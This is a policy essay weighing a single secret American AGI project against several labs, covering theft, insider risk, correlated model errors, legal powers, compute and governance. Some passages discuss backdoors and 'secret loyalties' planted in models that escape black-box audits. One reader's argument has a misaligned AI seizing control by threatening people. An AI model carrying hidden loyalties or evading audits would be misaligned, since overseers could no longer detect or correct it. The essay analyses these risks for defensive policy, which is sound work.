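Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, restricted access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. Restricted access came out best in only 7.7% of combinations when the range was narrower, but in 32.3% when it was wider.

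Restricted access in the model is much milder than "share none", since approved customers can still use the AI. A closed project would cut off defenders completely, but it would also stop adversaries from copying the AI through its answers, so it could shift the balance either way. The model also leaves out the race to build the next system. It is a better guide to withholding a hacking AI than to withholding AGI, which a government might want to keep from a rival even if doing so seriously harmed its own hospitals.

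### Whether a few months would be enough

Supporters of a closed project can accept nearly all of this and reply that the project only has to keep its secrets until it has used its lead, perhaps to spend six months checking that its AI is under control. The best closed models are now several months ahead of open ones, so a policy that added a few more months could matter a great deal, especially if AI were speeding up research.

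This is their best reply, because it makes most of the leaks in this history tolerable. Fuchs's spying, for example, did not stop the United States from building the bomb first. The reply also gives them a reason to plan for failure. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a centralised project to have a response ready in case someone steals its weights.

The reply depends on when the secret gets out. A spy who copies the weights on the day the project finishes takes away most of its lead at once. If nobody notices the theft, the project may continue to act as if it were still months ahead.

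Security must also gain the project more time than it takes away. A project that needs two years at full speed would take almost three months longer if security slowed it by 10%, and two years longer if security halved its pace. In the invented example above, ending copying and halving theft and leaks gained seven months, enough to make up for the 10% slowdown but not the halved pace.

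## Does one project create a single point of failure?

Merging five laboratories would leave thieves with one target instead of five. It would also leave the country with only one AGI effort, which a single traitor, hidden flaw or bad decision could ruin. The project would be what engineers call a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone brings down the whole system. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum essay, argues that concentrating the technology in one place makes it more vulnerable to catastrophic accidents and irresistible to attackers.

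Whether several projects would be safer than one depends on how many must fail to cause a disaster. Extra projects make a disaster more likely if a single project's failure is enough to cause it, but less likely if it happens only when every project fails.

### One failure or five

A thief who wants AGI needs to break into only one of the laboratories developing it. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If a merged project were guarded well enough to halve the risk each company faced, its chance of a theft would be 10%.

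Suppose that each project has a 20% chance of building an AI with a dangerous flaw that nobody notices, and that one sound system is enough to contain all the faulty ones. Disaster then happens only if every project builds a flawed AI. With one project the risk is 20%, and with five independent projects it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

These figures are invented, and the last one is far too optimistic because it assumes that nothing could make the five projects fail together. Suppose instead that half of each project's 20% risk of failure comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty training method that all of them use. There is then a 10% chance that all five fail at once. The chance of five separate failures is negligible, so the total stays at about 10%. Having five projects instead of one would therefore halve the risk of total failure rather than reduce it by a factor of 600.

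Reliability engineers call this a beta factor model. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, it is the most basic way to calculate such failures, and it assumes that every component fails when the shared cause occurs. In this example, a second project would provide nearly all the benefit, bringing the risk down to 11%.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on theft. If half of each company's risk came from a flaw in software that all five used, the thefts would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one theft would fall to 50%.

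| What goes wrong | One project | Five independent projects | Five projects with half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, where one breach is enough | 10%, with better guards | 67% | 50% |
| A hidden flaw, where every project must have one | 20% | 0.03% | 10% |

### Why separate laboratories might fail together

Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one fault disables several supposedly independent systems. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for them among components that are alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

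By that test, private AI laboratories are poor backups for one another. They train similar designs on much of the same web text, buy chips from the same few suppliers and hire one another's staff. One company makes most of the monitoring chips that Harris and Harris worried about. One outside firm, which also had other customers, built all four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems.

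Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Laboratories may therefore become worse backups for one another as their models improve.

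Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Measured against the majority opinion of 100 people, all nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

Kohli estimates that the panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, and here *r* was 0.39. Adding more similarly correlated models could never raise the number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

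Even a calculation based on how often pairs of models fail together can underestimate how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), whereas the rate at which pairs failed together implied only about 2.3%. Chen concludes that some common cause affects the whole group in a way that pairwise comparisons can't reveal. But 17 problems is a small number, and a few badly written ones would produce the same pattern.

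These are all mistakes on test questions. Nobody knows whether hidden goals or backdoors are as closely correlated as these mistakes, so the assumption that half the risk is shared could be too high or too low. Assuming that none of the risk is shared is much harder to defend.

### Drawing from the urn

The case for redundancy assumes that good systems can contain bad ones. If they can't, every extra project only adds another chance of disaster.

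A reader made this argument in the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a research note from Forethought. The reader adapted Bostrom's comparison of inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn that might contain one capable of destroying civilisation. Here, each new AGI is a draw, and some of the balls are misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers didn't intend. More projects mean more draws, and if one misaligned system is enough to cause disaster, the risk grows with each project, as the risk of theft does.

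The reader thinks one bad system would probably be enough, because destroying is easier than protecting. People are easy to kill, and a hostile AI might gain control just by threatening a few of them. A friendly AI built three months earlier might not help much. The reader would prefer one tightly controlled project that inspects each system carefully, uses the good ones for safety research and doesn't build another until it is confident of the result.

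Whether this argument is stronger than the case for redundancy depends on how often good systems could contain bad ones. The table assumes that each project has an independent 20% chance of failing, and that nothing is left to contain the damage if they all fail.

| Chance that good systems contain the bad ones | Risk with one project | Risk with two | Risk with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 36% | 67% |
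| 50% | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| 70% | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| 100% | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |

Two projects are safer than one if containment works more than half the time. Five are safer than one only if it works about 70% of the time, and safer than two only if it works almost 90% of the time. One of the Forethought note's authors reached a similar view without this calculation, writing that two projects are probably better than one and probably better than six.

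In reply to the urn argument, the same author said that one good project might save all the others. It could find a reliable way to make AI safe and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable work to their competitors.

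The author expects the good project's influence to matter more for the next few years, but thinks this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. The arithmetic seems right to me, because containment becomes less likely as systems get stronger, which raises the risk.

Merging the American laboratories would still leave more than one chance of disaster. A project takes a new risk each time it trains a stronger model, so one hurried project could take risks as often as several careful ones. China would also still be taking its own risks. If five American projects and one Chinese project each had an independent 20% chance of disaster, merging the American ones would reduce the chance of at least one disaster from 74% to 36%.

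### One target for every thief

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether a merged project would be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would probably have more money for security than any one company, and access to the government's best protection.

But some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, not the number of projects. In a hypothetical from the note's discussion, the government merges three laboratories of 100 employees each to beat China. It funds the merged project heavily and ends up with 1,000 employees, any of whom could be careless or a spy.

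A single project can also involve many separate organisations. The F-35 fighter was one American programme, with more than $50 billion spent on its intellectual property alone. China stole many of the designs, partly by attacking less secure companies working on the programme, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk published on a forum.

A merged project would also attract more attacks. Peterson and colleagues point out that small software projects often escape attack because larger ones are more tempting targets. A lone AGI project would have no other AGI projects to draw attackers away from it.

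This could cancel the advantage of better guards. The 10% figure applies if the merged project faces no more attacks than each company did. But a hostile state that had one team of hackers for each of the five companies could send all five teams against the merged project. If each team had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. If the state also doubled the number of teams because the target was now more valuable, the chance would be 65%, almost the same as for the five separate companies.

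The real increase would probably be smaller, because a defence that stops one team may stop the next. But the attacks might start earlier, before the project had finished building its defences. One reader objected that an early theft would do less harm, since the stolen model would be weaker. An author replied that they weren't confident strong security would be ready before the models became dangerous.

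Another reader argued that several projects would be only as secure as the weakest one. The author answered that each project has to be secure enough, but not necessarily as secure as a merged project, and expected that the government could protect two to five projects against leading intelligence agencies. If so, security does not require merging them, though the government would still have to make every company accept the protection.

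Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but more tempting to thieves, and that it is unclear which effect would be larger. It thinks centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has both the skill and the most reason to try. Security is therefore a stronger reason to merge projects if the goal is to prevent misuse than if the goal is to win the race.

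### A corrupted insider

Stronger external security does little to stop someone who already works inside. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, the political scientist Scott Sagan calls insider threats "ubiquitous" in important national security organisations, although most employees are loyal. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

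More guards may not help, because guards can be thieves themselves. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan examines calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks and warns that such efforts can increase the danger they aim to reduce.

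In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replies that a larger force also makes it easier to require two people to be present for any critical task. If one guard in a hundred is corrupt, a force of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one corrupt guard, but two guards picked at random have only a one in 10,000 chance of both being corrupt. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

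An AGI project could apply the same two-person rule to anyone who copied the weights or changed the training code. This would stop most lone traitors, but it would work less well against people who recruited each other, as Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law. It would also fail if a corrupt director could choose both people or suspend the rule.

If several companies were developing AGI, a corrupt director would control only one of them. *AI centralization and the One Ring* calls the single point of control the core difficulty of a centralised project, but warns that a few separate projects might collude. Internal checks can protect a project from its staff much more easily than from whoever can remove the checks.

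### A hidden loyalty in the only model

An insider could also tamper with the model itself. Forethought uses "secret loyalties" to mean undetected biases in an AI towards the interests of its developers or another small group. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions chosen by whoever planted it. A foreign spy or the project's own leaders could introduce either.

Running more copies of the model provides no protection against a flaw in its weights, because every copy has the same weights. If an army used 10,000 copies of a compromised AGI, the flaw could affect all of them at once.

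Tests may not find a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studies models in which researchers planted such loyalties. A loyalty limited to particular circumstances can escape auditors who can only question the model and read its answers. Some ordinary models also gave answers that looked loyal, which would make a real loyalty harder to recognise. The experiments don't show how often anyone plants a loyalty in a commercial or military model.

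Forethought thinks a secret loyalty would probably be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts could expose it. But Forethought also acknowledges that fierce competition could give chief executives an excuse to skip the checks that would have found it.

A closed project could create some independence by having two teams train separate models, with different staff, code and data, and then check each other's work. This could catch a flaw that one person planted in one model. It would not help much if the flaw came from data or equipment that both teams used, or if their shared boss had ordered it. The project would also have to divide its chips between the teams, which would give up some of the advantage of merging the laboratories.

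Using AI to do the checking creates another common cause of failure. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers tends to overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it makes some of the same mistakes. A secret project that used its old model to approve its new one could miss flaws that both models share.

Human reviewers would need to see the model's internal workings and training records as well as its answers. A government could give cleared reviewers this access, but they still wouldn't be independent of the government.

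### A mistake that nobody contradicts

Loyal staff with an untampered model could still misjudge whether it was safe. If several companies were building AGI, each would have a reason to look for mistakes in the others' work. In a closed project, the people who made a mistake might be the only ones able to notice it.

This kind of rivalry can exist inside one government. The US Navy and Air Force used to disparage each other's nuclear weapons systems as they competed over their roles in the Cold War. According to a Cato Institute paper (2013), they stopped once that competition diminished in the 1960s. An AGI project could keep competing teams for the same purpose, but the competition would have to be real, with money and chips at stake. Such competition could also bring back some of the pressure to rush that merging the laboratories was supposed to remove.

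Some readers of the Forethought note see fusion research as an example of what happens without such competition. One argues that supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, won most of the government funding for about half a century and left better designs undiscovered. Another replies that fusion was hard before recent advances in magnets and materials. Nobody knows whether a better design was available, so the example is weak evidence at best.

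Even if one team is right, the leaders also have to know which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined the answers of 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the mistaken majority often looked like a consensus.

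A project director could avoid a single point of failure by letting any one team stop a training run. But if each of five teams had an independent 10% chance of raising a false alarm on a safe run, they would stop about 41% of safe runs. Leaders in a race would be tempted to take the veto away. Still, competing companies have no veto over one another's runs, so a project that kept one could be safer than an unregulated industry in this respect.

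Internal teams are least useful when they share a mistaken assumption. If everyone has read the same intelligence reports, trained under the same managers and accepted that China is about to win, five teams may give the same wrong answer. An outsider might disagree, but wouldn't see the answer under a "share none" policy.

### Losing the main site

Fire, sabotage or war could also destroy the project's main data centre. Even the cheap attack described to Harris and Harris could disable one for months. If five companies were each developing AGI and one lost its data centre, the other four could keep working.

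A single project can avoid much of this weakness by using several sites. Copying a few terabytes of weights to a second site is cheap, so a fire at one site need not destroy the model. Backup computing power is much more expensive, because a spare data centre needs its own chips and electricity. The project could instead divide its chips among several sites and work more slowly if it lost one.

But every site that holds the weights is another place to steal them. If each site has an independent 10% chance of being destroyed and a 10% chance of theft, adding a second site reduces the chance of losing every copy from 10% to 1% but raises the chance of at least one theft from 10% to 19%. Arms Control Wonk (2009) described a similar danger for Pakistan, where creating a second nuclear arsenal outside the normal depots could make the weapons less secure. An AGI project could reduce the problem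 by encrypting its backup and storing the key elsewhere, although any site running the model would still need usable weights.

Extra sites would also offer less protection if they all depended on the same power grid, software update or supplier of spare parts, and an enemy willing to bomb one data centre might bomb three. Five private companies would have many of the same weaknesses, so the risk of losing a site is a weaker argument against merging them into one project than the risk of a corrupt director or a hidden flaw in the only model.

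## Could a government build it and stay at the frontier?

All of these dangers arise only if a government manages to build the project. The United States would have to gain control of private companies' laboratories, then fund and staff them, and keep them at least as productive as before.

### What American law allows

The most obvious tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and direct scarce materials to defence work. It also protects competitors from antitrust charges when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement, so willing laboratories could pool their methods.

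The Defense Production Act is much weaker against a company that refuses. It originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Under current regulations, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's usual terms of sale, or if the supplier makes the item only for its own use. A laboratory could cite the first exception to defend its usage rules and the second to keep an unreleased model, though it isn't clear that a court would agree.

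The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to publish if disclosure would harm national security. Roughly 6,000 secrecy orders are in force. But the system works through patent applications, and AI laboratories mostly keep their best training methods secret instead of patenting them.

The furthest-reaching secrecy law is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home without government money. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which leaves out most of what a private laboratory discovers. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have to define the secret. That would be harder than it was for bomb design, a narrow subject, because the mathematics behind an AGI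 is largely the same as that behind a translation app. Free speech would be another obstacle. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after others published similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such a ban is constitutional.

A president would need Congress to authorise the outright seizure of a laboratory. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay owners just compensation, usually the market value, and the court has held that trade secrets can count as property. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs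 don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At ten times revenue, a multiple chosen only for illustration, Anthropic alone would cost about $450 billion.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to force Anthropic, a leading laboratory, to change its terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the terms for military use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated AI.

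On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

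Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. He did not use the Defense Production Act. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were unlawful. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. The Pentagon was still free to choose other suppliers.

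The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, saying that judges should not manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

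The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, but Lin's ruling against the wider boycott still stands. The government is still appealing Lin's March order (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

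Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon and argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the armed forces face when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the government to want a model it can use on its own terms, but it can get one from another company, as it did, without owning a laboratory.

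The dispute was a discouraging test of coercion for anyone planning a national project. The government used its power to exclude a company, which does not help it absorb one. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, from $9 billion to $30 billion. A larger threat might have worked better, and the April decision suggests that judges would defer to the government more in an emergency.

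Forcing Anthropic to hand over Claude would also have had limited value. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, but the model can't improve either. A government that seized the current model would still need the company's researchers to train a better one. If Katsas's fear of manipulation was reasonable when Anthropic was a willing supplier, it would be more reasonable if its staff were forced to work.

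### Money, chips and electricity

The most detailed estimate of a national project's size is in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the same research group that reported Anthropic's revenue. Berg and Ho base their budgets on two earlier national projects. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, equal to about $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo moon programme cost 0.8%, or $244 billion. They calculate that a project on this scale could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, by the end of 2027. A 100-day training run could then use about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

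The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought supplying this power was feasible because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

Private investment has since overtaken these figures. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP and nearly four times Apollo's share. OpenAI alone forecast that its data centres would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. A company spreads its capacity over many sites and uses much of it to serve customers, so the national project's largest training run could still be bigger than any one company's. But a government that spent the same share of GDP as it did on Apollo would no longer outspend the industry, so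 most of its advantage would have to come from merging what the companies already have.

Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. By its central estimate, half would be 8 million H100 equivalents, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million. A merger of all five would therefore have had at most 4.7 times OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI's own supply has been growing about fourfold a year, so the merger would have been worth at most slightly more than one year's growth. This agrees with Berg and Ho's estimate that consolidation alone would bring forward the growth in computing power by about a year.

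A government can make that gain only once. To keep growing, the project would have to buy more chips, and under a "share none" policy it would have no customers to help pay for them. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data centre capacity from xAI. Both companies can make these commitments because they have sales revenue and investors who expect it to grow much larger. Taxpayers would have to replace the money from both customers and investors.

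The closed project could use the chips that now serve customers for research, but this is also a one-off gain. Epoch AI calculates that once the top laboratories have absorbed most of the world's AI chips, continuing to grow fourfold a year would mean more than doubling the industry's spending every year. That would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. A project that kept its AI out of the economy would give up the growth that might pay for that spending.

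A military project would also get fault reports only from the few people allowed to use its model, whereas a commercial developer gets them from many more users. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

### Who would work there

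Many of the researchers the project needs come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some immigrants have become citizens and could get security clearances, but foreign nationals normally can't.

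Clearances are also slow. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic before allowing it to support top secret work. Checks on individuals for top secret clearance averaged roughly eight months in early 2025. A project could start with temporary clearances or let people work on less sensitive tasks while they waited, but either would weaken the security that is supposed to justify the project.

Other researchers might refuse to join. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although signing a brief is much easier than resigning. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, but only about a dozen are known to have resigned over it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman in 2023, but they had a job offer waiting.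 If every American laboratory were merged, dissenters who quit would have to move abroad or leave the field. Many would probably stay for that reason, though they might work with less enthusiasm.

Pay would be a smaller problem if a contractor ran the project, because the contractor could pay more than civil service rates. It would still have to compete for researchers with companies like Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very large sums and recruited some of them personally.

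### What compartmentalisation cost the Manhattan Project

Szilard told Congress after the war that General Groves's compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because scientists who each held half of an important idea were in different compartments. He disliked Groves and couldn't have measured the delay, but others on the project described similar problems.

At Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman supervised young soldiers who operated calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what they were working on, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Part of the gain came from a better way of running several problems at once, but Feynman, telling the story decades later, said the soldiers began to invent improvements like this only after they understood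 the purpose of the work.

Secrecy was also dangerous. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know enough about the material they were handling to store it safely, and enough of it in one place could have started a chain reaction. Scientists at Los Alamos had to insist that the workers be told. In an AGI project, an engineer who didn't know what a model had done in another team's tests might give it access it shouldn't have.

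The rules were looser at Los Alamos, where scientists with a white badge could discuss almost any technical matter with one another. Groves had planned to put them in uniform, but several leading physicists objected, and the University of California ran the laboratory with a largely civilian staff. An AGI project could copy this arrangement, but it would then depend more on vetting, because anyone who got in could learn a great deal.

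### Would one project be faster or slower?

A merged project might be faster because it would pool the companies' chips and the methods they now hide from one another, or slower because of bureaucracy, secrecy and the loss of competition. Forethought says it isn't clear which effects would be larger. It adds that China might respond by trying to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, or could merge its own laboratories more efficiently, leaving America with a smaller lead than before.

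Whether the merger would bring AGI sooner depends on how much the project slows work and how far away AGI is. Suppose the merger immediately provides a year's worth of progress, but the project then works a fraction *s* more slowly than the separate companies would have. If the companies would have reached AGI in *T* years, the project needs (*T* − 1)/(1 − *s*) years. It finishes sooner only if *s* is less than 1/*T*. If moving staff and chips to a secure site also stops work for six months, the limit falls to 0.5/(*T* − 0.5).

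| Time to AGI without a merger | Largest slowdown at which merging still saves time | The same, if the move costs six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 33% |
| 4 years | 25% | 14% |
| 8 years | 13% | 7% |

A merger therefore makes most sense for a sprint, since over a longer period even mild bureaucracy uses up the initial gain. But if the move delays work by a full year, there is no gain, however near or far AGI is. A year doesn't seem pessimistic, given that Harris and Harris warn the project would need a new data centre and that Anthropic waited 18 months for its clearance. The project could avoid some of this delay by initially leaving researchers where they were, but security would be weaker.

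A year's gain may also be an overestimate, because computing power is only part of progress. By Aschenbrenner's estimate of tenfold progress a year, having 4.5 times as many chips is worth about eight months. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, yet its model led the December 2026 index. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic has bought far more computing power since 2025, but it suggests that how a laboratory works can matter as much as how many chips it has.

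The best evidence would come from measuring how fast a laboratory improves its models, relative to its computing power, before and after it adopts the rules of a closed project. Without nationalising anyone, the government could ask two companies to pool their chips for one training run and to have some of their staff work under strict compartmentalisation while a similar group works normally. If the pooled run did much better than either company's trend and the restricted group slowed by only 10%, as Aschenbrenner supposes, the case for merging would be much stronger. If the restricted group slowed by half, a merger would save time only if AGI were less than two years away.

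### Control without ownership

The government could get much of what it wants from a closed project without buying or running the laboratories.

| Form of control | What the government could demand | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | Everything, including an end to sales | A new law, compensation and staff who stay |
| Contracts | Military versions, delivery dates and usage terms | Money and a willing supplier |
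| Licences | Tests before training or release, and the right to refuse | A new law, except for exports |
| Security rules | Vetting, isolated networks and inspections | A condition in a contract, or a new law |

The Pentagon already has eight companies' AI on its classified networks through contracts, despite Anthropic's refusal. Security rules would be the most useful addition, because they address theft directly. Forethought suggests that Washington could set very high security standards and let companies work out how to meet them, since the money at stake would give them a strong reason to comply. As RAND found, companies would probably still need the government's help against foreign intelligence agencies.

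These lighter controls wouldn't pool the companies' chips or stop them from competing, though a licence could require them all to pause for the same test. They also wouldn't hide the industry's progress from China. Someone who thinks that AGI is a year away and that any visible progress is dangerous could reasonably find these controls inadequate.

Forethought also describes a compromise in which a single project trains the models, and many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. This would keep the chips pooled and recover some of the revenue and user feedback, but break a "share none" policy. Harris and Harris likewise wanted to leave the research to the companies.

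Lighter controls are easier to reverse if they prove mistaken. The government lifted its June export order against Anthropic within three weeks. Congress could return a nationalised laboratory to its owners, as it did with the railways the government took over in the First World War, but researchers who had left might not come back.

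## Who would control it, and by what right?

Even a government that could build AGI as quickly as private companies would need some right to control it. Supporters of state control usually say that right comes from elections.

### The democratic case for state control

Courts and elections can restrain a government, as Aschenbrenner argues, but the head of an AI company answers to a board and investors, and sometimes barely to them. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. The Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches also restrict federal agencies, but mostly not companies.

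The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of frontier AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. A chief executive can't kill millions of people in half an hour, but can decide to release a model that other people later use to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Gibbons thinks the analogy is useful because it emphasises the danger of giving individuals so much responsibility. Sam Altman, one of those executives, has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

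These are good reasons to prefer an elected government, but they assume that voters can find out what it is doing. As *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* points out, elections work as oversight only if voters and the incumbent's rivals have the information to judge the incumbent's performance. A closed project would move control of AGI from unelected executives to officials whose decisions voters couldn't see.

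### Public ownership without secrecy

A government can own an AI company without hiding its work. Several people proposed some form of public ownership in 2026, and none of their plans depends on a "share none" policy.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan on 18 June. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares into a public fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). A 5% dividend from the fund could pay every American a little over $1,000.

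A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harmed the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If the shares carried ordinary voting rights, exactly half the votes could block a proposal but not pass one. The commission could therefore stop a dangerous release more easily than it could make a company publish its safety tests.

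Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the state to seize the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and complains that most people have "no visibility into the labs". Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act, which no longer allows such seizures. He also dislikes how deeply the industry is embedding itself in the security state. A closed military project would give him the public control he wants, but it would embed AI development even deeper in the security state and leave the public with even less visibility.

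Public ownership could make AI development more open. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* suggests taking over the two companies if they fail in the financial markets and returning them to their original purposes. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to share its research.

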